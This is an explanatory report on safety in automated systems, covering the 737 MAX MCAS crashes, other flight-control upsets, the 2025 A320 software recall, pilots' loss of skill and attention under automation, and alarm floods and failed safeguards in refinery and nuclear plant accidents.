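Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed on March 10, 2019, shortly after leaving Addis Ababa, killing 157 people. By then Boeing had told airlines about MCAS, and the crew cut power to the stabiliser motor. But they had left the engines at takeoff thrust, and at high speed the force of the air on the tail made the stabiliser very hard to move by hand. Power to the motor then came back on, probably because the crew wanted to use the electric trim, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

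Investigators disagree about how much the Ethiopian crew contributed to the crash. The Ethiopian report names MCAS alone as the probable cause, according to Flightradar24's *Ethiopian 302 final report*. The NTSB objected that the report left out evidence that the sensor had lost its vane, most likely to a bird, and that it was misleading about what Boeing had told airlines. Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues* adds that some participants thought pilot performance had mattered more than the design. The crew's failure to control their speed probably made recovery harder. But bird strikes are foreseeable, and losing one small vane should not have created an emergency the crew had to recover from.

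### How the design was approved

Boeing rated a false MCAS activation as "major", which is less severe than "hazardous" or "catastrophic" and requires less analysis. In making this rating, Boeing assumed that pilots would respond within three seconds, in line with FAA guidance. According to AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*, Indonesian investigators found that the Lion Air pilots took longer and that Boeing had not considered repeated false activations.

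Boeing counted on pilots to respond correctly to a sensor fault, as Airbus had with blocked Pitot tubes before Air France 447. But the same fault also set off false warnings that made it harder for the pilots to respond. A single fault could therefore make both the automation and the pilots fail, so an analysis that treated their failures as independent would underestimate the risk.

The FAA's oversight also failed. Late in development, Boeing raised the maximum stabiliser movement per activation from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees, and some of the FAA officials assessing the aircraft did not know. Bellamy (2019) reports that the Indonesian investigators listed 89 findings and blamed the Lion Air crash on a combination of the misaligned sensor, gaps in pilot reporting and training, and the design and certification of MCAS. Better maintenance could have prevented that crash, but it would not have protected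 Flight 302's sensor from a bird strike.

Regulators grounded the MAX for 20 months. The redesigned MCAS compares both sensors, activates only once per false reading, and can move the stabiliser only by a limited amount. It switches off when the sensors differ, because two sensors can't show which one is wrong. Pilots can fly the MAX without MCAS, so for this one function, being off is close to a safe state.

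### Malaysia 124 and Qantas 72

Two earlier upsets show that adding sensors doesn't solve the problem if the software handles them badly.

On August 1, 2005, a Malaysia Airlines Boeing 777 was climbing out of Perth on autopilot. At about 38,000 feet, the crew received a false low-airspeed warning and the nose then pitched up, according to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *In-flight upset event, 240 km north-west of Perth, Western Australia* (2007). The crew disconnected the autopilot and regained control, but the aircraft climbed above 41,000 feet and lost a lot of speed, according to an FAA directive quoted in RVS's *B777, anomalous flight behavior and partial Loss of Control*.

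The false data came from a unit with six accelerometers, which measure changes in motion. One had failed in June 2001, and the unit had stopped using it. Defense Daily's *Fault Tolerance Versus Fault Containment* reports that a processor and a gyroscope in the unit failed later, without obvious effect. Then a second accelerometer failed during the flight, and a software error let the unit start using data from the first one again. Johnson and Holloway note that the unit passed this data to the autopilot and the main flight computer even though it had already identified the accelerometer as faulty. Backup parts in the unit had kept the aircraft flying for four years, but they had also let faults build up without anyone having to fix them.

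On October 7, 2008, a Qantas Airbus A330 was cruising at 37,000 feet when one of its three sensor units started sending brief false values, or spikes. If an angle-of-attack reading jumped, the flight computers filtered it out by using the last good value for 1.2 seconds. But if another spike arrived just as that period ended, the software accepted it. That happened on this flight, and the computers pushed the nose down to prevent a stall that wasn't happening.

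The pitch-down command lasted less than two seconds, but FlightGlobal reports that it threw almost everyone not wearing a seat belt against the ceiling. It injured at least 110 of the 303 passengers, according to ATSB's *In-flight upset* (2011). A milder pitch-down followed nearly three minutes later. The kind of protection that caused these injuries might have saved the Air France 447 crew.

Both crews recovered partly because they were flying above 36,000 feet and the false commands didn't persist. The MAX crews were only a few thousand feet up. Disconnecting the autopilot helped on the Malaysian flight, but it couldn't stop MCAS, which operated only when the autopilot was off.

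### The 2025 Airbus A320 recall

On October 30, 2025, a JetBlue A320 flying from Cancún to Newark suddenly pitched down at 35,000 feet in smooth air. It lost only about 100 feet, but 18 passengers and four flight attendants suffered minor injuries, according to the NTSB's preliminary findings in Adam Report's *Airbus A320-232, N605JB, incident occurred on October 30, 2025* (2026). The autopilot stayed on and corrected the pitch after four or five seconds. According to an early American assessment in BEA's *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue*, the upset probably happened during a switch between two elevator aileron computers (ELACs), which control surfaces on the tail and wings.

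Airbus suspected that radiation had corrupted the computer's data. A high-energy particle can flip a bit in a chip, changing a 0 to a 1 or the reverse. According to *Single Event Upset*, from the Belgian space-weather centre SIDC, Airbus tested possible causes on a simulator connected to real aircraft parts and ruled out everything except radiation. Airbus referred to "intense solar radiation", but there was no solar particle storm that day, so SIDC considers a cosmic ray more likely.

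Aircraft computers should be able to withstand a flipped bit. In *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?*, Daniels (2026) explains that several channels typically do the same calculation so the correct ones can outvote a corrupted one. Software can also keep several copies of important values. Daniels, an engineer who helped write the main standard for aviation software, suspects that a recent ELAC update added a function without enough of this cross-checking, but says this is only a guess.

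On November 28, Airbus told airlines to go back to the previous software version. European and American regulators made this mandatory the same day, and affected aircraft could not carry passengers until airlines had made the change. The recall covered about 6,000 of the roughly 11,300 A320-family aircraft in service. By December 1, fewer than 100 still needed the fix, according to Airbus (2025).

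Fortune's *Airbus warns A320 fleet needs software fix after incident* (2025) quoted unnamed sources who expected about 1,000 older jets to need new hardware. Either that estimate was too high or the work went much faster than expected.

Investigators still haven't publicly confirmed the cause. EASA, the European regulator, calls the computer's malfunction a "possible contributing factor" in *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (July 2026) and warns that in the worst case an uncommanded movement could overstress the aircraft's structure. In its announcement of the directive, EASA says more firmly that a software update introduced the susceptibility. Both statements can be right, because engineers may have found a weakness in the update without proving that it caused the JetBlue upset.

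### Shared software

A worn part usually endangers one aircraft, but a software flaw exists in every aircraft running the same version. This also makes a rare flaw more likely to show up. Suppose a flaw causes an upset once in a million flying hours, and 6,000 aircraft each fly eight hours a day. An upset would happen somewhere in the fleet about every three weeks, even though any single aircraft would have one only about every 340 years on average.

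If investigators identify the flaw, airlines can install the fix as easily as they installed the faulty software. The A320 repair was quick partly because airlines could go back to an earlier version. The same was true in 2005, when the FAA told Boeing 777 operators to reinstall older software, as FlightGlobal reported. The MAX had no trusted earlier version of MCAS, so Boeing had to redesign MCAS.

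Going back to old software also has drawbacks, since the withdrawn A320 update was meant to protect against loss of control, according to FlightGlobal's *A320 grounding linked to software update*. The suspected weakness had reached half the fleet because software is easy to copy.

Duplicating a computer protects against a random hardware fault, but any software flaw will be in both copies. Airbus therefore gives the A320 a second type of flight-control computer, with different hardware and software. This makes the computers less likely to all fail from the same cause, although it adds cost and doesn't help if they all receive the same false data.

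Aircraft that share software won't necessarily all fail at once, because a particle hits one computer at a time. A solar storm on November 11–12, 2025 raised radiation at cruising altitudes to nearly ten times its normal level while the A320s still had the suspect software. EASA's directive mentions only the JetBlue upset, so the storm apparently didn't cause a wave of similar upsets. Perhaps a bit had to flip in a particular place at a particular moment to cause one.

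### False satellite positions

Interference with satellite navigation can affect many aircraft at once. Jamming drowns out the signals so that the receiver cannot calculate its position, while spoofing imitates them, so the receiver may calculate a false position that looks valid. A second identical receiver gives little protection against spoofing because it picks up the same false signals.

A false position can then spread to other systems. Modern terrain warnings depend on that position, so a spoofed aircraft at cruising altitude can get an urgent warning to pull up. Pilots have reported such warnings, though there doesn't appear to be a reliable worldwide count. One false alarm at 35,000 feet is rarely dangerous. The bigger danger is that crews start to ignore the warnings or switch them off, as happened with earlier false alarms, and then lack protection near mountains.

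Careen's 2026 IATA presentation, *Safe Flight Operations in a more fragmented and conflicted world*, reports that GPS signal-loss events have increased by 60% since 2023. That figure may miss much of the spoofing, since a spoofed receiver doesn't always lose its signal. EconoTimes' *GPS Interference Raises Civilian Flight Risks as Spectrum Contest Grows* reports that ICAO recorded 36,253 interference events from January 2023 through September 2024, or about 1,700 a month, while a separate working group estimated 41,000 spoofed flights in a single month. That would be a little over 1% of the world's airline flights. The two counts probably differ so much because they measure different things and many events go unreported.

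Careen points out that crews can still navigate safely without GPS because they have procedures and other means of navigation. He wants governments to keep ground-based radio beacons until better alternatives exist. *Aviation Cybersecurity* (2026), from the US Congress' audit office (GAO), found that the FAA had no defined way to monitor all jamming, spoofing and similar threats in real time.

### How often does this happen?

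The Qantas upset was the only known case of its kind in more than 28 million flying hours on A330s and A340s, according to Australian Aviation's *Computer fault blamed for QF72 Qantas nose dive*. With only one event, the 95% range for the true rate runs from about once in 5 million hours to once in a billion hours. Airbus changed the software afterwards, so this estimate applies to the old design. Investigators never found what triggered the data spikes.

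The rate of fatal accidents of this kind can be estimated roughly from the two MAX crashes. Large jets made around 300 million flights in the ten years to 2025, which gives about 0.007 crashes per million flights, similar to the 2025 rate for controlled flight into terrain. But both crashes came from the same flaw, so they are weak evidence of how often manufacturers introduce such flaws. The risk was also concentrated in the MAX fleet rather than spread across all large jets, and fewer than 400 MAX aircraft were in service when regulators grounded them.

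The number of accidents of this kind also depends on how analysts classify them. In 2009, a faulty altitude sensor caused a Turkish Airlines 737's autothrottle to cut the thrust too early on approach to Amsterdam, and nine people died. An analyst could classify the accident as automation acting on false data or as the crew's failure to monitor speed.

Engineers can measure how often sensors fail or particles flip bits, but not how many dangerous combinations they have overlooked. Crews' responses to those combinations are also hard to predict. In December 2018, after the Lion Air crash, an internal FAA analysis estimated that an unmodified MAX fleet would have about 15 fatal crashes over its lifetime. The estimate assumed that 99 crews in 100 would handle a false MCAS activation correctly. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix, and the Ethiopian crash came three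 months later.

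## Do people lose skill and attention when automation does the work?

Heavy use of automation probably erodes pilots' skills and attention, but its effect on accidents is much less certain. People often use "skill loss" to mean several things. Hand-flying skill is the ability to read the instruments and move the controls accurately. Thinking skill is judgement, such as knowing where the aircraft is, what comes next and which instrument is wrong. Monitoring depends on attention, and a pilot who has kept every skill may still stop watching a system that almost never fails.

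### What 16 airline pilots could still do

Psychologists studied hand-flying and thinking as separate skills long before glass cockpits. In 1971 Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots to fly on instruments, stopped them from flying for four months, then tested them again. The pilots had kept most of their skill at scanning the instruments and handling the controls, but were much worse at recalling procedures and keeping track of their position.

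In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner, Geven and colleagues looked for the same pattern in pilots who fly constantly but leave most of the work to automation. They tested 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots, who averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours, in a NASA simulator. All 16 had practised flying on basic instruments during early training, but only two still practised, even occasionally, with the autopilot off and without the flight director's steering guidance.

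The pilots' hand-flying held up fairly well. During arrivals, they strayed more than 10 knots from an assigned speed 8% of the time with the autopilot and 15% with neither the autopilot nor the flight director, a difference that chance could explain. They made few errors on the approach. They had more trouble with the missed approach, when the pilot abandons the landing and has a lot to do at once. Flying it by hand, they made speed errors on 12 of 32 assignments without the flight director, compared with 2 of 32 with it.

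The researchers then took away the flight management computer and had the pilots navigate by radio beacon. Only one of the 16 made no significant errors. Fifteen tuned the beacon correctly, so they still knew how to work the equipment, but the pilots had trouble keeping track of the flight. Four didn't start a descent to an altitude they had just read aloud from the chart. Seven misjudged or missed the point for abandoning the approach by at least two nautical miles, and three went below the minimum altitude.

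The researchers also made instruments fail, after secretly disabling the warnings that would normally have alerted the pilots:

| Failure | Noticed a problem | Checked other instruments | Found the cause | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altimeter lagged | 16 of 16 | 11 | 13 | 12 left their assigned altitude |
| Heading indicator was wrong | 15 of 16 | 10 | 9 | 6 left their assigned heading |
| All airspeed readings were wrong | 16 of 16 | 15 | 15 | 15 set off the stall warning |

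Almost all the pilots noticed that something was wrong, but many kept following the faulty instrument. The airspeed failure resembled the one on Air France 447. Fourteen pilots lowered the nose at the first stall warning, but only five added thrust. Half the pilots had at most two stall warnings, and the others had four to 13. Pilots who said their airline training included puzzling instrument readings did no better than the rest, perhaps because they had practised only a few familiar failures.

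These results show what the pilots couldn't do, but not how much skill they had lost, because the researchers hadn't tested the same pilots years earlier and had no comparison group that flew without automation. The other pilot in the cockpit had also been told not to point out problems, so a normal crew would probably have done better. None of the 16 practised beacon navigation, which 747 pilots rarely need, so their trouble with it is less worrying than their difficulty with faulty instruments.

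### Does recent practice help?

If skills fade without use, pilots who have flown by hand recently should do it better. Ebbatson tested this in *The Loss of Manual Flying Skills in Pilots of Highly Automated Airliners* (2009) on 66 Boeing 737 pilots from a British low-cost airline. Each flew an approach and a missed approach in a simulator with one engine shut down and no autopilot, autothrottle or flight director. An examiner rated 22% of them only "tolerable", meaning they weren't necessarily endangering the aircraft but shouldn't serve as an example. All of them had just passed their annual licence check.

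Ebbatson found that pilots who had flown more approaches by hand in the past month tended to hold their airspeed more steadily, but total flying hours didn't predict how well pilots flew. Among 46 pilots, the correlation between recent practice and variation in airspeed was -0.44 after allowing for total hours, so practice accounts for about a fifth of the differences between pilots in airspeed variation. Ebbatson had more than 70 measures of performance and found 12 significant results, when chance alone should have produced about four. Pilots who had spent years on less automated aircraft used the controls somewhat differently, but didn't hold the speed or flight path any better.

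The correlation doesn't prove that practice made these pilots better. Good pilots may enjoy flying by hand and so do it more often.

*A Flight Simulator Study to Evaluate Manual Flying Skills of Airline Pilots*, a German study by Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues, compared pilots whose schedules gave them different amounts of practice. The 27 long-haul captains had averaged 3.4 landings in the past 30 days, and the 30 short-haul first officers had averaged 16.6. The airline picked nearly all of them at random, so the study didn't attract only confident volunteers. In the simulator, the autopilot failed and the pilots had to follow the radio beams to the runway by hand.

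Seven of the captains (26%) and two of the first officers (7%) strayed outside the limits for a pilot licence test. With only nine failures, chance could just about explain that gap. But the captains' typical deviation was more than twice as large as the first officers', and chance is a much less likely explanation for that difference. The effect sizes ranged from 0.27 to 0.79, where 0 means no relationship between the group and the size of the deviations.

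However, the captains were also 20 years older than the first officers and flew the Airbus A340, which is much heavier than the first officers' A320. The first officers had reportedly practised hand-flying in their latest simulator sessions, while the captains had worked more on decision-making.

*Flying the Needles* (2016), by Haslbeck and Hans-Juergen Hoermann, deals with some of these problems. It covers 126 captains and first officers from both fleets, probably including most of the original 57 pilots. Whether a pilot flew long-haul or short-haul predicted accuracy best, and recent practice mattered more than total experience or the time since flight school. *Stirring the Pot* (2018), a later analysis of the same pilots by Haslbeck, Hoermann and Gontar, gives figures that put the long-haul pilots about twice as far from the ideal path as the short-haul pilots between 1,000 and 270 feet.

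Age is therefore unlikely to explain the whole difference, but the type of aircraft still might. Long-haul pilots would land only a few times a month even in an aircraft with no autopilot, so the study is better evidence about lack of practice than about automation. A 1995 simulator study by Patrick Veillette examined automation more directly. According to Haslbeck and colleagues, it compared airline pilots used to different degrees of automation and found that those used to more of it strayed significantly further from the ideal flight path.

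Pilots' opinions of their own skills are a poor substitute for these tests. In Ebbatson's sample, 77% thought automation had made their hand-flying worse. But Flight Safety Foundation's *Diminishing Skills?* describes an experiment in which 30 airline pilots rated their skills highly and then flew all five basic instrument manoeuvres below the standard for a US airline pilot's certificate.

### Watching a system that rarely fails

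*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) describes the best-known experiment on monitoring, which tested 40 people on a simple desktop flight simulation. Participants steered and managed the fuel by hand while automation checked for system malfunctions. The automation missed some malfunctions, which the participants were supposed to catch.

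For some people, the automation's reliability stayed constant, either high or low. For others, it switched between high and low every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, people with constant reliability detected about 33% of the malfunctions that the automation missed, compared with about 82% for people whose automation kept changing. When watching for malfunctions was their only task, people did it well regardless of how reliable the automation was.

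So people can monitor automation, at least for a couple of hours, but they tend to neglect it when something else needs their attention. Pilots usually have other tasks to do, especially at the busiest times.

The psychologist Neville Moray objected to calling this complacency. If a gauge is almost always right, it makes sense to look at it less often, and even someone who divides their attention perfectly will miss some failures. To show complacency, researchers would have to show that people looked less often than they should have, not just that they missed failures. This is a good argument against blaming the operator, but the missed failures are still just as dangerous.

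The laboratory automation was also far less reliable than a cockpit. Even at its better setting, it missed about one malfunction in eight, which gave participants something to catch roughly every five minutes. A pilot may wait years for a serious failure. Molloy and Parasuraman came closer to those conditions in 1996 by having the automation fail only once in a 30-minute session. When participants were also doing the other tasks, more of them caught the failure if it came in the first ten minutes than in the last ten. The session was far shorter than a pilot's career, but the result suggests that rarer failures make the problem worse.

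*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, concludes that complacency affects experts as well as beginners and that simple practice doesn't cure it. It also discusses automation bias, in which people miss a problem because the automation didn't flag it, or act on a wrong recommendation without checking. In a 1998 simulator study by Kathleen Mosier and colleagues, airline pilots missed about 55% of the automation failures that they could have caught by checking other displays. When a false message reported an engine fire, virtually all of them shut the engine down, even though other indications showed that it was fine.

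People also differ a lot in how much they rely on automation and how well they monitor it. Gawron (2019), in *Nothing Can Go Wrong*, describes an experiment in which a third of the pilots kept using an automated aid the whole time it was failing. She also cites a study of 40 students in which those who scored high on a questionnaire about trust in automation were worse at monitoring it.

Thinking skills may fade partly because pilots monitor the flight less. Casner and colleagues interrupted their pilots about every two minutes to ask what they were thinking about. Pilots reported thoughts unrelated to the flight 20% of the time with the autopilot on, and 7% of the time when they flew by hand without the flight director. Those whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and had more stall warnings during the airspeed failure (0.76).

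Pilots still practise navigation while the computer flies if they follow the route instead of daydreaming. That would explain the correlations, but a simpler explanation could also be that some people are less attentive with or without automation. With 16 pilots, the true correlation for navigation errors could be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.8.

### More hand-flying, better monitoring

Regulators mostly try to get pilots to fly by hand more often. In 2013 the FAA and EASA advised airlines to encourage this on ordinary flights. In its 2022 guidance on flightpath management, the FAA also called for airlines to have a hand-flying policy and to give pilots chances to practise when conditions are suitable.

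This is only advice, and the binding rules on recent experience require little. An airline pilot generally needs three takeoffs and three landings in 90 days, and can leave the autopilot on until shortly before touchdown. The long-haul first officers in the German study averaged 2.4 landings a month, so they would have made more than twice the required number. Since 2019, US rules have also required airline pilots to practise hand-flying in a simulator, including slow flight, flight with unreliable airspeed readings, and instrument departures and arrivals.

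The kind of practice matters too. In Casner's sample, 11 of the 16 pilots sometimes flew with the autopilot off but the flight director on. This gives them practice in controlling the plane by hand, but they are still following a computer's instructions, and Casner and colleagues doubt that it maintains their instrument scanning skills. They suggest more practice without the flight director. They think cheap computer-based simulators could be enough for practicing navigation and diagnosing failures.

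Many pilots get little practice flying by hand. In a 1985 survey cited by Ebbatson, 87% of pilots who had recently moved to the Boeing 767 tried to fly by hand as much as possible on every flight. The pilots he tested two decades later flew an average of three approaches a month by hand, out of 25 flights. He notes that many arrival routes are now designed for the autopilot, and that pilots may worry about software that flags deviations in their flight data. *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis*, an article from the training-industry publisher Halldale, also attributes the lack of practice to this fear, and to restrictive airline policies.

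Practising with passengers on board carries some risk. Ebbatson describes an Airbus A321 whose crew chose to fly the approach to East Midlands airport by hand in fairly good weather. They had forgotten to select the approach mode, so the flight director gave no cue to descend. They switched the flight director off and carried on, but the pilot let the speed drop too far and the tail struck the runway. Several similar British incidents happened shortly before the pilot was due for a simulator check, which suggests that some pilots were using passenger flights to prepare. A simulator is a better place for rusty pilots to regain their skills, which they can then maintain by flying by hand on passenger flights in easy conditions.

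No one seems to have run a trial in which some airline pilots flew by hand more often for several months and others didn't, so the best estimate of how much this practice helps comes from correlations like Ebbatson's, which may exaggerate the benefit.

There is better evidence that people's monitoring can be improved, although it comes mostly from laboratories. In 1996 Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy gave participants ten minutes of manual control in the middle of a long automated session. Afterwards, these participants caught significantly more automation failures than people who had never taken over. In a 2008 experiment by Bahner, Hüper and Manzey, people who had seen the automation fail during training checked it more carefully later, but some of them still followed a wrong recommendation.

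Airlines can also have pilots monitor most closely when mistakes would be most dangerous. In a 2014 guide, a Flight Safety Foundation working group advises crews to save paperwork and other tasks for steady cruise rather than do them when the aircraft is about to change altitude or direction. This fits the 1993 finding that competing tasks cause much of the harm. It is also easier for pilots than watching reliable instruments for ten hours, though whether it reduces accidents is unknown.

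### The weak link to accidents

The FAA's 2013 working group heard widespread concern about skill loss but found little direct data, because airlines rarely measure hand-flying. Three years later, the US transportation department's inspector general found that the FAA didn't know how often airline pilots flew by hand. Airlines record flight data, but Ebbatson considers their usual measures too coarse. A large jet responds slowly, so it can stay close to the right path even while the pilot struggles with the controls.

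Accident statistics can't show whether automation eroded pilots' skill. Ebbatson cites a US analysis in which 64% of airline accidents from 1990 to 1996 involved at least one "skill-based error", and a British review that listed flight handling as a cause in 29% of fatal accidents worldwide from 1997 to 2006. Neither figure shows that the pilots had once been better, because in an accident report a rusty pilot's mistake can look the same as one made by a pilot who was tired, startled or never very good. The co-pilots of Air France 447 had never trained to fly by hand at high altitude, so they can't have lost that skill through disuse.

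Asiana 214 is better evidence of skill loss. The airline encouraged its pilots to use as much automation as possible, and the NTSB thought that with more hand-flying practice, the pilot might have noticed the falling speed and added power. But the crew's confusion about the autothrottle was at least as important.

The accident record also doesn't suggest that skill loss has outweighed the benefits of automation. Fatal loss-of-control accidents became much rarer over the two decades when pilots' skills were supposedly declining, though skill loss could still have kept the accident rate from falling further.

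Automation can have a large effect on how pilots perform in a simulator and still have a tiny effect on accidents. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a crew has to fly a difficult approach by hand once in 10,000 flights, and that one pilot in four strays outside the limits. Most of those pilots would correct the error or abandon the landing, so suppose that one in 1,000 of these errors ends in a fatal crash. That is one crash in 40 million flights, or about one a year worldwide at current traffic. If only one error in 100,000 ends in a crash, there would be about one crash a century. We can't tell from the simulator studies which rate is closer to the truth.

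There is fairly good evidence that pilots who have recently flown by hand do it better, and stronger evidence that busy people monitor reliable automation poorly. Lack of practice and poor monitoring could plausibly affect the number of accidents, but the evidence for this is weak, and accidents are now too rare to settle the question. Airlines could learn more from serious incidents if they recorded how much each pilot had recently flown by hand.

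## How did accidents change in automated process plants?

Refineries, chemical works and nuclear power stations also became safer on most recorded measures, but their records are much less complete than aviation's. Their best-known accidents involved misleading instruments and overloaded operators, as aviation accidents did. But in the plants, safety equipment was more often missing, broken or overridden, whereas on the 737 MAX the automation itself flew the aircraft into danger.

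### Layers of protection

Plant designers put several layers of protection between a small fault and a disaster. In a vessel that fills with flammable liquid, for example, a control loop normally holds the level steady. If the level rises too far, an alarm sounds and an operator closes the feed valve. If the operator doesn't, a separate shutdown system closes it. If pressure still builds up, a relief valve opens and sends the contents to a flare, which burns them. The last layer is a physical barrier that limits the damage, such as the wall around a fuel tank or the containment building around a reactor.

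If the layers fail independently, their failure probabilities multiply. Suppose, in round invented numbers, that the control loop fails once in ten years, the operator misses one alarm in ten, and the shutdown system and the relief valve each fail one time in 100. The expected frequency of a burst vessel is then:

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001 per year, or once in a million years

But the layers often have parts in common. HSE's *Control systems*, from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, explains that control, alarm and shutdown systems may be independent or may share elements such as displays, logic and power supplies. Suppose all three depend on one level sensor, and a tenth of the control loop's failures happen because that sensor sticks at a normal reading. This happens once in 100 years, and neither the alarm nor the shutdown system will then respond. Only the relief valve is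 left:

0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 per year, or once in 10,000 years

The plant is now about 100 times as dangerous as the first calculation suggested, although it has the same number of layers. Losing the sensor would be a common-cause failure, as when ice blocked all three of Air France 447's Pitot tubes.

### Milford Haven, 1994

On the morning of Sunday, July 24, 1994, lightning started a fire at Texaco's refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, and disturbed several of its units. Operators shut most of them down but kept running the catalytic cracker, which breaks heavy oil into petrol and lighter products. About five hours later, at 1:23 pm, about 20 tonnes of escaped hydrocarbons exploded. Twenty-six people had minor injuries. Many more people would have been nearby on a working day.

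The trouble began when a valve at the outlet of one vessel stuck shut while the control system showed it as open. Pumps kept adding liquid until the vessel was full, and the relief valves sent the excess to the flare system. The drum that collects liquid before the flare then overfilled. Texaco had earlier changed the way the drum emptied, which left it less able to remove liquid quickly. The liquid ran into a corroded pipe meant for gas, and the pipe broke.

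In the last 11 minutes, the two operators received 275 alarms, or one every 2.4 seconds. Texaco had ranked 87% of the unit's alarms as high priority, so the ranking did little to help them decide which to deal with first. The Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association (EEMUA), an industry body, recommends ranking only 5% as high, 15% as medium and 80% as low, according to *Human Factors Considerations in Satellite Operation's Human-Computer Interaction Technologies* (2021).

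HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven* also criticises the control-room screens, which gave no overview of the process. An overview could have shown that much more liquid was entering the vessel than leaving it. But its list of failures includes poor maintenance, the unassessed change to the plant, and attempts to keep the unit running when it should have been shut down. Better alarms might have helped the operators find the stuck valve sooner. Shutting down the unit would have worked even if they never found the valve, and they had most of the morning to decide to do so.

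HSE concluded that plant safety should not ultimately depend on an operator's response to an alarm. A 1998 study for HSE found similar alarm problems across industry, according to Human Factors 101's *Alarm management*.

### Why digital controls produced so many alarms

In older control rooms, each alarm had its own wiring and lit tile on a panel, so adding one took money and space. In a digital control system, an alarm is a software setting that costs almost nothing to add. Offshore Engineer's *Cause for alarm* describes an oil platform whose control system had more than 10,000 alarms.

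Most alarms are quiet when the plant is running normally. But if a pump stops, flow and pressure drop and downstream tanks start to empty, and each change can set off several alarms. A reading that hovers around its limit can also trigger the same alarm repeatedly. Several hundred alarms in the first ten minutes of an upset are common offshore, and operators often start acknowledging them without looking.

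Industry guidance typically defines an alarm flood as more than ten alarms in ten minutes, and EEMUA considers more than 100 in that time "definitely excessive". The alarm rate at Milford Haven was equivalent to 250 in ten minutes.

Control rooms had floods of alarms before digital systems made them easier to create. The Three Mile Island nuclear plant had conventional alarm panels, and more than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes of its 1979 accident.

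### Toledo, 2022

Almost three decades after Milford Haven, an alarm flood contributed to two deaths at an Ohio refinery that already tracked its alarm rates. The US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board's *Fatal Naphtha Release and Fire at BP-Husky Toledo Refinery* (2024) counts 3,712 alarms in the 12 hours before the fire.

At 5:41 pm on September 20, 2022, an operator opened a valve to relieve an overfull drum. This sent naphtha, a flammable liquid similar to petrol, to another part of the plant. The naphtha overflowed a tower there and ran into a drum meant for fuel gas. Workers draining that drum by hand released naphtha onto the ground, where the vapour ignited at 6:46 pm. The fire killed two brothers who worked at the plant. Insurance Journal (2024) puts the property damage at about $597 million.

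The most frequent alarm in the last 75 minutes was for high flow into the fuel gas drum, a clue to where the liquid was coming from. At one point it sounded 22 times in a minute. CSB found no evidence that anyone in the control room responded to the alarm, and the valve stayed open until 18 minutes after the fire started. An operator had also temporarily hidden two high-level alarms on the overflowing tower, using a feature designed to reduce nuisance alarms.

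The main American standard for alarm management, ISA 18.2, recommends that a plant spend less than about 1% of the time in an alarm flood, measured over at least 30 days. The refinery was in flood 0.3% of the time in February 2022, 0.7% on the day before the fire, and 69% on the day of the fire. CSB points out that 1% of a month is about seven hours, and a plant can meet the target even if all seven fall on one operator's shift.

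The CSB also thinks the refinery could have made the flood more manageable with techniques already in the standard. One is to stop an alarm from sounding over and over by not letting it reset until the reading is well clear of the limit. Alarms sounded 765 times in the last 75 minutes, and six alarms accounted for 47% of those soundings. But even if engineers had silenced all six, the operators would still have received about 54 alarms every ten minutes, more than five times the threshold for a flood.

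Closing the valve automatically when the tower got too full would have been more reliable. Project documents show that engineers considered this and called it "good design", but decided that the tower's pressure relief valve was enough. They may have deleted the automatic closure before anyone built it. The relief valve protected the tower from bursting, but the naphtha escaped through other pipes. The engineers' analysis had not included that route, so counting layers of protection against a burst tower gave them false confidence.

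The refinery had also had a warning in 2019, when an operator opened the same valve and naphtha reached the same drum. Operators closed the valve in time, and BP added no automatic safeguard afterwards. Flight crews had similarly coped with blocked Pitot tubes before Air France 447. In both cases, the earlier recoveries made the danger look smaller than it was.

The refinery has since installed automatic draining and limited how far the valve can open. The refinery now also analyses alarm floods daily, according to CSB's *Status Change Summary*. CSB asked the International Society of Automation to add targets for individual alarm floods, such as a maximum peak rate, to its ISA 18.2 standard.

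### Three Mile Island, Texas City and Buncefield

In each of these accidents, operators had a plausible reason for a wrong belief:

| Accident | Instruments showed | Operators believed | What was happening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | Relief valve light off, water level high | The valve had closed and the cooling system was too full | The valve was stuck open and the reactor was losing water |
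| Texas City, 2005 | About 8 feet of liquid in a tower, slowly falling | The level was under control | The liquid was about 158 feet deep |
| Buncefield, 2005 | A petrol tank steady at about two-thirds full | The tank still had room | The tank kept filling until it overflowed |

The light at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, showed whether the control system was sending power to hold the relief valve open. It went out when the power stopped, even though the valve had stuck open. Emergency pumps started automatically to replace the lost water, but the operators cut back their flow because they thought there was already too much water. About half of the reactor core melted. The containment building kept in most of the radioactive material, and studies have found no clear effect on public health.

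At Three Mile Island, the automation took the right action, and the operators overruled it. But the design of the display had misled them, as had their training, which stressed the danger of overfilling the system. A relief valve had also stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio in 1977, and operators there had reduced the emergency flow for the same reason. They recovered, but the crew at Three Mile Island never received the warning. The main failures were therefore in the design of the control room and in how the industry trained operators and shared lessons.

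An explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 workers and injured 180 other people, Insurance Journal reports. Operators restarting a distillation tower pumped liquid in for about three hours while the outlet was shut. The procedure called for automatic level control, but they had set it to manual. The level sensor covered only about the bottom ten feet of the tower and was miscalibrated, so its reading drifted down as the liquid got hotter. A separate high-level alarm didn't work, and the tower had no automatic shutdown to stop the feed.

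The CSB put most of the blame on BP's management, whose failures included years of cost-cutting and poor maintenance. The control-room operator had worked 12-hour shifts for 29 days in a row. Working automation would probably have prevented the accident, but BP would have had to pay for it and maintain it.

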